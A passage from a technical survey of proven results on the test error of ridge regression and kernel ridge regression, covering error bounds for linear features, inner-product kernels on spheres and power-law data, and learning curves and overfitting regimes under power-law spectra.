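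The theorem also covers very strong signals. As r² grows with σ² fixed and the eigenvalues of Σ bounded away from zero, the test error at the best ridge levels off at σ²/(1 − γ) if p < n, which is the test error of least squares. It grows in proportion to r if p = n, and to r² if p > n.

### Structured targets and the sign of the best ridge

Assuming random weights with no preferred direction excludes targets that lie mostly in the components with large eigenvalues. Two papers from 2020 removed this limitation. Richards and colleagues let the variance of each random weight depend on its eigenvalue through a fixed function. Wu and Xu assumed that the pairs of eigenvalues and squared weights have a limiting joint distribution. According to Hastie and colleagues, both papers obtain the exact limiting error, but neither bounds how far the error at finite n and p is from that limit.

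With a structured target, the best ridge can be zero or negative. For p > n, the training objective has no minimum when λ is negative, but the kernel form of the estimator, Xᵀ(XXᵀ + nλI)^(-1)y, stays well defined as long as −λ is smaller than every eigenvalue of XXᵀ/n. A negative λ lowers κ below its ridgeless value, which cancels part of the extra ridge from the small eigenvalues. Wu and Xu gave conditions that determine the sign of the best ridge.

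We can get a simple condition from the formula. Differentiating the predicted test error E with respect to κ at λ = 0 shows that a slightly negative ridge is better than none when

∑_i L_i(1 − L_i)² v_i² > (E/n)·∑_i L_i²(1 − L_i).

The left side reflects how quickly the unlearned part of the target shrinks as κ falls, and the right side reflects how quickly error amplification grows. If the weights have no preferred direction, v_i² is proportional to s_i on average, so the right side is larger whenever there is noise. This agrees with Dobriban and Wager's finding that the best ridge is positive.

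The earlier example has n = 100, ten eigenvalues equal to 1, a thousand equal to 0.01, and a target of variance 1 in the ten large components. The condition holds when σ² is below about 0.068. At σ² = 0.01, the predicted excess risk is 0.0119 without a ridge and 0.0087 at the best ridge, which is about −0.03.

The condition also applies to the hidden-variable model of Hastie and colleagues, who considered only positive penalties and found that the best one tends to zero. In their setting with 20 samples per hidden variable, the condition fails at p/n = 5 but holds at p/n = 50, so a slightly negative ridge should do even better at the larger ratio.

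### Fixed targets and additive error

Hastie and colleagues proved explicit error bounds for a fixed target and a general covariance. They assume that:

- the entries of z are independent, with finite moments of every order;
- the eigenvalues of Σ are bounded, and so is the average of 1/s_i;
- p/n lies between two positive constants and stays away from 1.

Then, with probability at least 1 − C/n^D for any chosen D, the bias differs from its predicted value by at most

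C‖β‖² / (λ·n^((1−ε)/2)),

and the variance by at most C/(λ²·n^((1−ε)/2)), where ε can be as small as one likes. The constant C depends on D, ε and the assumed bounds, but not on the details of Σ or β. For the ridgeless fit, they also require every s_i to stay above a positive constant, and the error bound weakens to n^(−1/7). They do not consider this exponent optimal and expect the true one to be −1/2.

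The result also covers some targets that are not linear in the observed features. Suppose the label also depends on unobserved features, and all the features are jointly Gaussian. The label is then a linear function of the observed features plus independent noise, so the unobserved features only raise the noise variance σ². If additional features capture more of the target, the ridgeless error can be lowest at p > n.

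These bounds are additive, meaning they limit the absolute difference between the true and predicted values. Suppose the bound is 0.01. If the predicted excess risk is 0.5, we know the true value to within 2%, but if the predicted excess risk is 0.001, the true value could be anything from 0 to 0.011.

The condition on 1/s_i is also restrictive. For s_i = 1/i² and p = 1,000, the average of 1/s_i is about 334,000, and it keeps growing with p, so no single constant C works for every p.

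### The Gaussian comparison inequality

For Gaussian features, there is another proof that does not use resolvents. Misiakiewicz and Saeed credit it to Loureiro and colleagues, who derived the formula for kernels in the proportional regime, assuming that the eigenfunctions are independent Gaussians.

The proof turns ridge regression into a problem with both a minimum and a maximum. Write w = b − β for the error in the weights. The squared training error ‖ε − Xw‖² equals the maximum over u of 2u·(ε − Xw) − ‖u‖². The features now appear only in the term u·Za, where Z is an n×p matrix of independent standard Gaussians and a = Σ^(1/2)w. Gordon's inequality compares this problem with a simpler one, in which

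‖a‖(g·u) + ‖u‖(h·a)

replaces u·Za, where g and h are independent standard Gaussian vectors of lengths n and p. For any number c, the probability that the original optimum is below c is at most twice the probability that the simpler optimum is at most c. Because ridge regression is convex in w and concave in u, a matching inequality holds for values above c. If the simpler optimum concentrates near some value, the original one must therefore do so too. To locate the solution itself, one repeats the comparison using only those w whose test error differs from the prediction. If the simpler optimum over this set is clearly higher, the ridge solution cannot belong to it.

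The simpler problem has n + p random numbers instead of np, and the maximum over u has a closed form. In large problems, what remains is to minimise

(√E + h·a/√n)² + λ‖b‖²,

where E = σ² + ‖a‖² is the test error of b. In the eigenvector basis, setting the gradient to zero gives

a_i = −(1 − L_i)v_i − L_i·√(E/n)·h_i, with κ = λ√E/(√E + h·a/√n).

Substituting a_i into the expression for κ gives the usual equation for κ, and summing the squares of the a_i gives the formula for E.

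If we measured each target coefficient v_i directly, with independent noise of variance E/n, and multiplied each measurement by L_i, the total squared error of these estimates would equal the predicted excess risk of ridge regression. Cheng and Montanari call this the equivalent sequence model.

The comparison requires Gaussian features, but it does not require a squared loss, so it also applies to other convex fitting problems.

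### Multiplicative error and infinitely many features

Cheng and Montanari removed the restrictions on p/n and on small eigenvalues. The number of features can be infinite, provided the s_i have a finite sum, and the eigenvalues can fall towards zero. Their bounds are also multiplicative, meaning that the true bias and variance equal the predicted ones times a factor close to 1, so the formula remains informative as the risk tends to zero. For example, if the factor is within 1% of 1, a predicted bias of 0.001 means a true bias between 0.00099 and 0.00101.

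In the proportional regime with a fixed positive ridge, the relative error is nearly of order 1/n for the variance and n^(−1/2) for the bias. Hastie and colleagues had suggested that n^(−1/2) was the best possible rate for both. The error is smaller for the variance because the variance depends on a sum over all the sample eigenvalues, whose fluctuations are correlated and largely cancel. The bias involves only the direction β, so its fluctuations don't cancel in this way.

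For infinitely many features, the bounds are simplest when λ/κ stays away from both 0 and 1. With power-law eigenvalues, this means λ is about the same size as s_n. Cheng and Montanari expect the best ridge to lie in this range but do not prove it. Their theorem also limits the share of the total variance in very small eigenvalues. For every k up to n, the sum of the eigenvalues from the k-th onwards, divided by s_k, must not grow much faster than n. Power laws with a finite sum satisfy this condition easily.

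Without a ridge, their guarantees are much weaker. In the proportional regime with p > n, their bound on the relative error is of order n^(−1/14) for the variance and n^(−1/28) for the bias. At n = 10,000 these powers are about 0.52 and 0.72, so the theorem guarantees little at practical sample sizes. With infinitely many features and slowly falling eigenvalues, they prove a multiplicative bound for the ridgeless variance but no useful one for the bias. The formula still matched the ridgeless bias and variance well in their simulations with Gaussian features, so the limitation probably comes from the proof.

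Two other restrictions apply even with a positive ridge. First, the features must be concentrated, which here means that large deviations of their quadratic forms have exponentially small probability. Features with independent entries whose tails are no heavier than Gaussian have this property, as do some with dependent entries, but the features of most nonlinear kernels do not.

The other restriction is that the target must be very smooth, meaning that ∑_i v_i²/s_i² is finite. If s_i = 1/i² and the v_i² also follow a power law, then v_i² must fall faster than i^(−5). It only has to fall faster than i^(−1) for the target to have finite variance, and faster than i^(−3) for the weights to have finite length. The numerator of the bias, ∑_i (1 − L_i)²v_i², is at most κ²·∑_i v_i²/s_i², so the theorem leaves out targets whose bias falls more slowly than κ². Cheng and Montanari regard the smoothness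 condition as an artefact of their proof.

Misiakiewicz and Saeed lifted the smoothness condition. They proved new deterministic equivalents for expressions that contain the resolvent more than once, again for infinitely many features. For concentrated features, the relative error in the test error is at most

1/((nλ)^6·√n),

up to constants and slowly growing factors, and the bound holds uniformly over all targets of finite variance. It is useful when nλ does not shrink towards zero. A ridgeless fit can also qualify if the eigenvalues after the n²-th make up a fixed share of the total, because they then supply enough ridge themselves. The bound is relative to the test error, which includes σ². With noisy labels, a small relative error in the test error can still be a large relative error in the excess risk.

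### Weaker moments and unequal samples

In October 2026, Stark and Dörnemann studied the proportional regime under weaker assumptions on the data. The entries of z must be independent with bounded fourth moments. The eigenvalues of Σ must be bounded, but they may be arbitrarily small and their distribution need not converge. The samples need not be identically distributed, provided that they all have the same covariance. For example, half of them could have Gaussian entries and the other half random signs.

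For a fixed matrix Θ, the error in Tr(ΘQ) is at most a multiple of ‖Θ‖_F/√n, where ‖Θ‖_F is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The same rate holds for derivatives of the resolvent and for QΣQ. The variance involves Θ = Σ/n, whose norm is at most of order n^(−1/2), so its error is of order 1/n. The bias involves Θ = ββᵀ, whose norm is ‖β‖², so its error is of order ‖β‖²/√n. These rates match those that Cheng and Montanari obtained in the proportional regime, but the bounds here are additive. They hold uniformly over any bounded range of λ that stays away from zero, and they allow p/n to pass through 1. For the trace that Dicker studied, the error at a fixed λ is of order 1/n in probability even at p = n, so the n^(−1/8) rate was a limitation of the earlier proof.

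Samples with different covariances require a different formula. According to Stark and Dörnemann, the latest version of Louart's work covers this case for expressions with one or two resolvents. In *High-dimensional analysis of ridge regression for non-identically distributed data*, Bigot, Dabo and Male (2025) studied the test error when each entry of X has its own variance. They call the table of these variances the variance profile. One example is a mixture of groups with different diagonal covariances, if we know which group each sample belongs to.

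If the entries of the data matrix are independent, with variances that may differ and slightly more than four finite moments, and the weights are random with no preferred direction, the test error approaches a deterministic value almost surely. Each feature has its own effective ridge, so a single κ is no longer enough. If the variances are balanced across rows and columns, the ridgeless error has the same limit as with identity covariance. Other variance profiles produce error curves with new shapes. In one example, a quarter of the samples have nearly all their variance in three quarters of the features, while the remaining samples have nearly all of theirs in the other quarter. As p rises from 10 to 600 with n = 100, the ridgeless error shows triple descent, with one more peak and fall than in double descent.

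However, the best ridge is λ = σ²p/(r²n) for every variance profile, the same as for identically distributed samples. This follows from the earlier Bayesian argument, which holds for any feature matrix X, regardless of how its rows were generated.

### Settings, assumptions and error rates

In the table, "limit" means that the result gives the limiting error but no rate used in the discussion above. Rates omit constants and logarithmic factors.

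| Result | Features and covariance | Target | Ratio p/n | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dicker | Gaussian, identity covariance, best ridge only | Fixed | Between two constants | Additive, n^(−1/2), or n^(−1/8) if the range includes 1 |
| Dobriban and Wager | Independent entries, 12 moments, bounded eigenvalues with a limiting distribution | Random, no preferred direction | Converges | Limit |
| Richards and colleagues | Limiting eigenvalue distribution | Random, variance depends on the eigenvalue | Converges | Limit |
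| Wu and Xu | Limiting joint distribution of eigenvalues and squared weights | Structured | Converges | Limit |
| Hastie and colleagues | Independent entries, all moments, bounded eigenvalues, bounded average of 1/s_i | Fixed | Between two constants, away from 1 | Additive, nearly n^(−1/2); n^(−1/7) without a ridge |
| Loureiro and colleagues | Independent Gaussian | Structured | Converges | Limit |
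| Cheng and Montanari | Concentrated, eigenvalues with a finite sum | Fixed, ∑ v_i²/s_i² finite | Unrestricted, p may be infinite | Multiplicative, nearly 1/n for variance and n^(−1/2) for bias in the proportional regime |
| Misiakiewicz and Saeed | Concentrated, eigenvalues with a finite sum | Fixed, finite variance | Unrestricted, p may be infinite | Multiplicative on test error, n^(−1/2) if nλ does not shrink |
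| Bigot and colleagues | Independent entries with unequal variances, just over 4 moments | Random, no preferred direction | Converges | Limit |
| Stark and Dörnemann | Independent entries, 4 moments, bounded eigenvalues | Fixed | Between two constants | Additive, 1/n for variance and n^(−1/2) for bias |

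## What has been proven for kernel ridge regression

The features of most nonlinear kernels lack the independence and concentration that the theorems for linear features assume, so proofs for kernels have to use facts about particular eigenfunctions. Most of these proofs concern inner-product kernels, k(x, x′) = h(x·x′/d), where d is the number of input coordinates.

### Dependent features and heavy tails

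An input with d coordinates contains only d random numbers, but a kernel turns it into far more features. Suppose each coordinate is independently 1 or −1 with equal probability. The products x_i·x_l of two different coordinates are then eigenfunctions of every inner-product kernel. They are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance one, but far from independent. For example, x_1x_3 times x_2x_3 always equals x_1x_2.

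The sum of (x_1x_i)(x_2x_i) over i from 3 to d is a quadratic form in the features. Every term equals x_1x_2, so the sum has standard deviation d − 2, whereas independent features would give √(d − 2). For d = 102, that is 100 instead of 10. The random matrix derivation relies on quadratic forms staying close to their averages, and this kind of dependence makes them deviate more.

High-degree features also have heavy tails. For a standard normal input, the orthonormal polynomials of degree 1, 2 and 3 all have variance one, but their average fourth powers are 3, 15 and 93. A high-degree feature is thus small on most samples and very large on a few. Most standard kernels have features of every degree, so no single tail bound covers them all.

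### The proportional regime

When n and d grow in proportion, the nonlinear features turn out to have a simple effect. Misiakiewicz (2022), in *Spectrum of inner-product kernel matrices in the polynomial regime*, quotes a theorem that El Karoui proved in 2010. For inputs with identity covariance, the kernel matrix satisfies

K ≈ a·11ᵀ + h′(0)·XXᵀ/d + [h(1) − h(0) − h′(0)]·I,

where X holds the raw inputs, 1 is the vector of ones, and a = h(0) + h″(0)/(2d). Every eigenvalue of the difference between the two sides goes to zero.

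This happens because two independent inputs are nearly orthogonal in high dimension. Their inner product divided by d is about 1/√d, so the off-diagonal entries of K depend on h near zero, where h is almost linear. On the diagonal, x·x/d is close to 1, so the nonlinear part of h adds about h(1) − h(0) − h′(0) to each entry. A test input differs from every training input, so its kernel values with them depend almost entirely on the linear part. Kernel ridge regression therefore predicts like linear ridge regression with h(1) − h(0) − h′(0) added to nλ, and the theorems for linear features apply.

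*Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues, 2026) gives the version for inputs with a general covariance, with the average variance of a coordinate replacing 1. The paper describes the ridgeless fit as a linear function plus narrow spikes. The spikes fit the linear function's residuals on the training set, and a typical test input does not land on any of them.

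The exponential kernel, h(t) = e^t, has an extra ridge of e − 2, or about 0.72. With n = d, no explicit ridge, a linear target of variance 1, and σ² = 0.25, the formula gives an excess risk of 0.45. In the same setting, a linear kernel has unbounded excess risk without a ridge and an excess risk of 0.39 with the best ridge. So the nonlinear part of the exponential kernel removes the peak here nearly as well as a tuned ridge.

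But at this sample size, the model learns none of the quadratic or higher parts of the target. They act as label noise, even if the kernel could represent them exactly given enough data.

### The staircase on the sphere

Learning those parts requires n to grow as a higher power of d. The simplest setting has inputs distributed uniformly over a sphere of radius √d. The eigenfunctions of every inner-product kernel are then the spherical harmonics, which are polynomials grouped by degree. The number of harmonics of degree m, B_m, is close to d^m/m! when d is large. By symmetry, they all share one eigenvalue, μ_m/B_m, where μ_m is the kernel's total weight on degree m. As d grows, μ_m tends to the m-th Taylor coefficient of h. The eigenvalues fall by a factor of order d from each degree to the next.

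These eigenvalues make the equation for κ easy to solve when n lies well between B_m and B_(m+1). The degrees above m act as extra ridge, and κ is approximately (nλ + their total weight)/n, which is of order 1/n. Degrees with far fewer than n eigenfunctions have eigenvalues far above κ and learnability near 1, while degrees with far more have learnability near 0. The excess risk is then the target's variance in the unlearned degrees. Its plot against log n/log d is a staircase with a drop at each whole number.

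*Generalization error of random features and kernel methods* proved this for n of order d^q when q is not a whole number. The proof requires a wide gap between the eigenvalues the model has learned and those it has not. At the steps, where n is comparable to B_ℓ for some degree ℓ, the model has learned degree ℓ only in part, so the gap disappears.

Misiakiewicz analyzed the case where n is near B_ℓ, for inputs on the sphere and inputs made of random signs. The kernel matrix then splits into three pieces. Degrees below ℓ contribute a low-rank matrix with very large eigenvalues, and degrees above ℓ contribute approximately μ_(>ℓ)·I, where μ_(>ℓ) is their total weight. Degree ℓ contributes μ_ℓ times a matrix whose eigenvalues follow the Marčenko–Pastur law, even though the matrix is built from dependent features.

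The limiting error at a step is that of the equal-eigenvalue problem worked out earlier, with these substitutions:

- the number of features is B_ℓ;
- the signal r² is the target's variance in degree ℓ;
- the noise is σ² plus the target's variance in all higher degrees;
- the ridge is ζB_ℓ/n, with ζ = (nλ + μ_(>ℓ))/μ_ℓ.

Double descent can therefore recur at every step, even without label noise. Sollich had predicted this pattern, called multiple descent, for inputs of random signs. For fixed ζ, the formula gives the largest variance at n = (1 + ζ)B_ℓ. If df2 counts only degree ℓ, df2/n equals (√(1 + ζ) − √ζ)² at that point. For the exponential kernel without a ridge, ζ is about 0.72, 0.44 and 0.31 for the first three degrees. The variance at these maxima is about 0.27, 0.41 and 0.53 times the noise, so peaks are more likely at later steps. Whether the total error rises depends on how much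 learning degree ℓ reduces the error at the same time. A peak is visible only if ζ is small or degree ℓ has little signal compared with the noise.

Misiakiewicz also observed that linear regression on independent Gaussian features with the same eigenvalues has the same limiting error. So in this setting, the theorem proves the Gaussian universality that the replica and conservation-law derivations assume. It covers only "typical" targets, meaning that it holds with high probability when the target's coefficients are random. For a fixed target, the proof would need to control the degree-ℓ matrix in individual directions, which Misiakiewicz left open for ℓ ≥ 2.

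### Splitting the features into a low and a high part

Misiakiewicz and Saeed proved a general theorem that handles fixed targets and finite n. It separates the k features with the largest eigenvalues from all the rest. Write T for the sum of the eigenvalues after the k-th, and let

R = (nλ + T)/s_(k+1).

The theorem assumes that some k satisfies three conditions.

- Linear combinations of the low features have controlled tails, and quadratic forms in the low features stray from their averages by at most Φ times as much as independent features would allow, with Φ much smaller than √n.
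- The kernel matrix of the high features is close to T·I. The distance, relative to nλ + T, is of order √(n/R), and R is much larger than n.
- The part of the target in the high features has controlled tails too.

The proof first replaces the high part of the kernel matrix with T·I, which amounts to adding T to nλ. Only the k low features remain in the resolvent, and their quadratic forms concentrate well enough for deterministic equivalents. The high part of the target then behaves as independent label noise. With the eigenvalues scaled so that s_1 = 1, and nλ + T at most 1, the relative error of the formula for the test error is at most

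(Φ/√n + √(n/R)) / (nλ + T)^6,

up to constants and logarithms. The same conditions also yield a guarantee for generalized cross-validation.

On the sphere, let ℓ be the whole number closest to log n/log d (and at least 1), and put all degrees up to ℓ in the low part. Φ is then of order d^((ℓ−1)/2). For ℓ = 2 that is √d, the same factor as in the example with random signs. R is of order d^(ℓ+1), because the next eigenvalues are that small. The relative error is therefore of order

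√(d^(ℓ−1)/n) + √(n/d^(ℓ+1)),

again up to logarithms. At a step, where n = d^ℓ, this is of order d^(−1/2). Halfway between two steps it is worst, at d^(−1/4).

The theorem uses the formula at finite n and d, so we don't have to choose between limits such as n = 10d and n = d²/10, which both fit d = 100 and n = 1,000 but give different predictions.

In practice, though, the guarantee is only asymptotic. For d = 100 and n = 10,000, the two square roots add up to 0.2, but the logarithmic factor in the theorem is about two million. The evidence that the formula works at realistic sizes comes from simulations. Misiakiewicz and Saeed used d = 24, no ridge, σ² = 0.1 and a target with parts of every degree from 1 to 7. They compared three kernels whose eigenvalues fell by a factor of 8, 32 or 128 with each degree. The error fell steadily with n for the factor of 8 and had several peaks for the factor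 of 128. The formula matched the average error for all three kernels from n = 2 to n = 20,000. Single runs varied more, but their standard deviation was below 15% of the mean by n = 66.

### What the conditions exclude

The sphere theorem requires the kernel to put substantial weight on every degree up to some L with n ≤ d^L, and on the degrees beyond L. It also requires a fixed share of the target's variance to lie above degree L, which rules out low-degree polynomial targets. Misiakiewicz and Saeed chose these conditions to keep the statement simple and say that a more careful analysis could relax them.

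The requirement that nλ + T stay away from zero is harder to avoid. Suppose s_i = 1/i² and there is no ridge. Then R exceeds 2n only if k is at least about 2n, which makes T at most about 1/(2n). The factor (nλ + T)^(−6) is therefore larger than n^6, so the bound is useless. This is typical of a ridgeless fit to low-dimensional data with a smooth kernel. The sixth power is probably an artefact of the proof, since the exponent was not optimised.

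Some kernels fail the conditions because the formula is wrong for them. One example is Sollich and Halees's kernel, which is 1 for identical inputs and 0 otherwise. If all its features go into the high part, a single repeated input in the training set moves an eigenvalue of the kernel matrix from 1 to 2, so the matrix is not close to the identity. If they all go into the low part, the tail condition fails because each feature is zero at all inputs but one.

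The biggest obstacle in applications is that checking the conditions requires detailed knowledge of the eigenfunctions. Mathematicians have that knowledge for the sphere, random signs and a few related cases, but not for photographs.

### Inputs with unequal directions

Spheres and random signs treat all input directions alike, whereas in real data a few directions usually carry most of the variance. Wortsman and Loureiro (2025), in *Kernel ridge regression under power-law data*, studied Gaussian inputs with independent coordinates whose variances c_1, c_2, …, c_d are proportional to j^(−α) and add up to 1. The kernel is h(x·x′), where h has nonnegative Taylor coefficients. They proved that every monomial x_1^(b_1)···x_d^(b_d) has a corresponding eigenvalue that equals

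c_1^(b_1)···c_d^(b_d)

up to a factor that does not depend on d. The proof gets by without the eigenfunctions. It expands the monomials in Hermite polynomials, the orthogonal polynomials of the normal distribution, and shows that this change of basis cannot stretch or shrink anything by more than a constant.

For α < 1, the eigenvalues of degree m range from order d^(−m(1−α)), for x_1^m, down to order d^(−m). At α = 0 they all coincide, as on the sphere. They spread out as α grows, and degrees m and m + 1 overlap once α(m + 1) ≥ 1. At α = 0.25, only the gaps between consecutive degrees up to 3 remain. Above α = 0.5, every degree from 1 upwards overlaps with the next. For α > 1, Wortsman and Loureiro found that the eigenvalues within a single degree fall as i^(−α) up to logarithms, with the same exponent as the inputs. They also analysed the excess risk of one family of kernels with α < 1.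 The sample size it needs depends on the effective dimension of the inputs, which is of order d^(1−α), rather than on d.

Rizzi, Wortsman Zurich and Loureiro (2026), in *Learning between the peaks*, turned these bounds into exact limits for kernels and targets that are polynomials of finite degree. For α ≤ 1, the eigenvalue of a degree-m monomial is h_m·m! times the product above, where h_m is the m-th Taylor coefficient. They then verified Misiakiewicz and Saeed's conditions, which had previously been verified only for inputs without preferred directions, and worked out the formula for n of order d^q.

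The number of samples the model needs to learn the degree-m part of the target depends on which directions contain most of the target's variance. Rizzi and colleagues let the coefficient of a component with coordinates i_1, …, i_m be proportional to (i_1···i_m)^(−ω). If ω > 1/2, the sum of squared coefficients converges, so nearly all of the target's variance is in a few high-variance directions. The eigenvalues for those directions are of order d^(−m(1−α)), and κ is of order 1/n, so the model learns degree m when n is of order d^(m(1−α)) instead of d^m. With d = 100 and α = 0.25, learning the quadratic part of such a target takes on the order of 1,000 samples instead of 10,000, and learning the cubic part takes on the order of 32,000 instead of a million. If ω < 1/2, most of the target's variance is in the many low-variance directions, and the model still needs n of order d^m to learn degree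 m.

The variance does not depend on the target, and it still peaks when n is of order d^m, where the bulk of the degree-m eigenvalues begin to exceed κ. On the sphere, they all do so together, so the variance peaks as the model learns the degree-m part of the target. When the input directions have unequal variances and the target is aligned with the largest, the few components that matter for the target exceed κ at smaller n and add little variance. The variance peaks later, when the remaining components exceed κ, without a matching drop in bias.

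The peaks shrink slowly at first as α increases, and vanish as α approaches 1. For the exponential kernel cut off after degree 4, with n = d and no ridge, the formula gives a variance of 0.24σ² at α = 0 and 0.22σ² at α = 0.5.

Rizzi and colleagues also considered targets g(u·x) that depend on a single direction u. If u is the direction of largest variance, the early steps at d^(m(1−α)) appear. If u is a random direction, ω averages α/2, which is below 1/2 whenever α < 1, and the model needs d^m samples as before. So unequal input variances speed up learning only if the target is more aligned with the high-variance directions than a random direction is. These results rest on a conjecture that the eigenfunctions can be treated as Hermite polynomials.

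For α > 1, the sum T shrinks to zero as n grows, and the proof requires nλ to stay above a positive constant. Under this condition, the variance falls as n^(−(1−1/α)). A target with ω < 1/2 is harder to learn than on the sphere, because degree m takes on the order of d^(mα) samples. Rizzi and colleagues also evaluate the formula without a ridge and obtain a variance proportional to σ²(α − 1) that does not fall with n. Their proof does not cover this case, so the result has not yet been shown to hold for the true error.

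### Quantum kernels and diffusion models

*Double Descent in Quantum Kernel Ridge Regression* (Kamisoyama, Nagano and Terashi, 2026) extends the theory to quantum kernels, which compare two inputs through the states that a quantum circuit prepares from them. The proof uses the fact that such a circuit is a Lipschitz map, meaning that it stretches distances only by a limited factor. If the inputs are themselves Lipschitz functions of a Gaussian vector, the features are concentrated, and the formula holds in the proportional regime for every fixed λ > 0. A circuit with b quantum bits gives at most 4^b features. The formula already agreed closely with simulations for 3 and 5 quantum bits, which give at most 64 and 1,024 features.

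Diffusion models generate images and other data by removing noise step by step, learning each step by regression. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues replaced the neural network with an inner-product kernel and let n grow in proportion to d. The kernel again becomes linear plus a correction, but here the correction averages the fit over the noisy copies of each training sample instead of acting as a ridge. The model can then generate only Gaussian data, however complex the training distribution. Overfitting is harmful here because, as the training error vanishes, the model loses the covariance of the data and treats its input as pure noise, although it does not reproduce training samples.

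### Kernels, data distributions and limits

| Result | Kernel | Inputs | Limit | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Karoui | Inner-product | Concentrated | n proportional to d | Kernel matrix is linear plus extra ridge |
| *Generalization error of random features and kernel methods* | Inner-product | Sphere, random signs | n of order d^q, q not whole | Staircase |
| Misiakiewicz | Inner-product | Sphere, random signs | n proportional to d^ℓ | Limiting error for typical targets, including peaks |
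| Misiakiewicz and Saeed | Inner-product, weight on all degrees up to L and beyond | Sphere | Finite n up to d^L, d large | Relative error √(d^(ℓ−1)/n) + √(n/d^(ℓ+1)) up to logarithms, fixed target |
| Wortsman and Loureiro | Inner-product, nonnegative coefficients | Gaussian, power-law variances | d grows | Eigenvalues up to constant factors |
| Rizzi and colleagues, α < 1 | Polynomial inner-product | Gaussian, power-law variances | n of order d^q | Relative error tends to zero, polynomial target |
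| Rizzi and colleagues, α > 1 | Polynomial inner-product | Gaussian, power-law variances | n of order d^q, nλ bounded below | Relative error tends to zero, polynomial target |
| Kamisoyama and colleagues | Quantum | Smooth functions of a Gaussian vector | n proportional to p, fixed λ > 0 | Limiting error |
| Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues | Inner-product, for denoising | Concentrated, general covariance | n proportional to d | Limiting errors during training and the generated distribution |

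## Learning curves when eigenvalues follow a power law

On a high-dimensional sphere, a kernel's eigenvalues fall in steps, and so does the error. When the input dimension is fixed, the eigenvalues of many kernels fall smoothly, roughly as a power of the index i, with an exponent that depends on the kernel and the geometry of the inputs. Suppose s_i = i^(−α) and v_i² = i^(−a), with α and a both above 1 so that the sums over i are finite. The formula then predicts that the error also falls as a power of n, and gives both the exponent and the constant. These curves attract wide interest because the test error of large neural networks also follows power laws in the amount of training data, as Atanasov and colleagues note.

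### The effective ridge and the noiseless error

At λ = 0, the equation for κ becomes ∑_i 1/(1 + κi^α) = n. The terms decrease with i, so replacing the sum with an integral from zero to infinity changes it by at most 1. The integral equals c_α·κ^(−1/α), where c_α = (π/α)/sin(π/α), and therefore

κ ≈ (c_α/n)^α.

For α = 2 and n = 100, this gives κ ≈ 0.000247, compared with 0.000244 from the exact sum. Learnability is 0.5 at i = n/c_α, about the 64th component in this case.

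Without noise, the excess risk is ∑_i (1 − L_i)²v_i² times the amplification factor 1/(1 − df2/n), which tends to a constant. Components far beyond the n-th are almost entirely unlearned, and their total variance is of order n^(−(a−1)). For components far below the n-th, 1 − L_i is about κi^α, so each contributes about κ²·i^(2α−a). Bordelon and colleagues found that the error falls as

n^(−min(a−1, 2α)).

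If a − 1 < 2α, the sum of the contributions κ²·i^(2α−a) is dominated by its last terms, near i = n, and is of the same order as the unlearned tail. The error then comes from components the model has not yet learned, so *Locality defeats the curse of dimensionality in convolutional teacher-student scenarios* (Favero, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2021) estimates it as the target's variance beyond the first n components. This estimate has the right exponent but the wrong constant. With α = a = 2 and n = 100, it is about 0.01, while the excess risk is nκ, or about 0.025, because the target coefficients match the eigenvalues.

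If a − 1 > 2α, the sum of v_i²/s_i² converges and the error is about κ² times that sum, up to the amplification factor. Most of the error then comes from the largest components, which the model learns almost perfectly but still shrinks slightly. With α = 2, a = 6 and n = 100, the predicted error is about 2·10^(−7), or 10,000 times the target's variance beyond the hundredth component. The first component alone causes about 60% of the error. A smoother target would not improve the exponent, because κ remains positive and shrinks every component.

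A fixed ridge on the unnormalised kernel matrix slows learning. If nλ is held at a constant δ, then κ is close to δ/n once n is well above δ^(−1/(α−1)), and the exponent becomes min(a−1, 2α)/α. With α = a = 2, the error falls as 1/n at first and as 1/√n later. If λ itself is held fixed, κ cannot fall below λ and the error does not go to zero.

### Fitting pure noise

To find the effect of noise, we need df2. The derivative of κ·df1 with respect to κ is df2, as in the random matrix derivation. Here df1 ≈ c_α·κ^(−1/α), and differentiating gives

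df2 ≈ (1 − 1/α)·df1.

Without a ridge, df1 = n, so the amplification factor 1/(1 − df2/n) tends to α. When the model fits pure-noise labels exactly, its test error therefore tends to ασ². Convergence is fast; for α = 2, the formula already gives 1.99σ² at n = 100.

For any spectrum at zero ridge, the same derivative gives an amplification factor of −d(log κ)/d(log n), which is the rate, as a power of n, at which κ falls at that sample size. If κ falls as n^(−α), noise is multiplied by α. The factor is close to 1 if κ falls only slightly faster than 1/n, and it grows without limit if κ falls faster than any power of n.

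### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) classifies learning methods trained on noisy labels by the limit of their test error as n grows. Overfitting is benign if the limit is σ², the lowest possible error. It is tempered if the limit is finite but above σ², and catastrophic if the error grows without bound. The paper applies this classification to the formula for a fixed target of finite variance. The bias for such a target vanishes as n grows, so the limit depends only on how much the noise is amplified. The table omits constants inside κ.

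| Eigenvalues, no ridge | κ | Limit of test error | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| i^(−1)·(log i)^(−α′), α′ > 1 | n^(−1)·(log n)^(−(α′−1)) | σ² | Benign |
| i^(−α), α > 1 | n^(−α) | ασ² | Tempered |
| exp(−i^(2/d)) | exp(−n^(2/d)) | Unbounded | Catastrophic |

The Laplace kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖/w), has α = 1 + 1/d for inputs that fill d dimensions, so its predicted excess risk tends to σ²/d. The neural tangent kernel of a fully connected ReLU network has the same exponent on a sphere. The Gaussian kernel has the spectrum in the last row. Its amplification factor grows roughly like n^(2/d), which is slow when d is large. In simulations by Mallinar and colleagues, the error started to diverge at larger n when the inputs had more dimensions. Any of these kernels becomes benign if nλ stays at a positive constant, because κ then falls only as 1/n.

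In the same simulations, with pure noise as labels, overfitting was tempered for the Laplace kernel. For the Gaussian kernel, it was catastrophic without a ridge and benign with one. For artificial Gaussian features with an exact power-law spectrum, the error at n = 1,024 was close to ασ² across a range of α. Overfitting also looked tempered in image classifiers trained until they fit every noisy label, and it was nearly benign in classifiers stopped early.

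However, this classification applies to the formula's predictions, and for kernels the formula assumes Gaussian universality. We can test the formula in one dimension, where the ridgeless Laplace fit approaches linear interpolation between neighbouring samples. A fraction t of the way between two samples, the noise in the fit has variance (t² + (1 − t)²)σ², which averages 2σ²/3. The true test error therefore tends to about 1.67σ². The formula predicts the right kind of overfitting, but its value of 2σ² is 20% too high.

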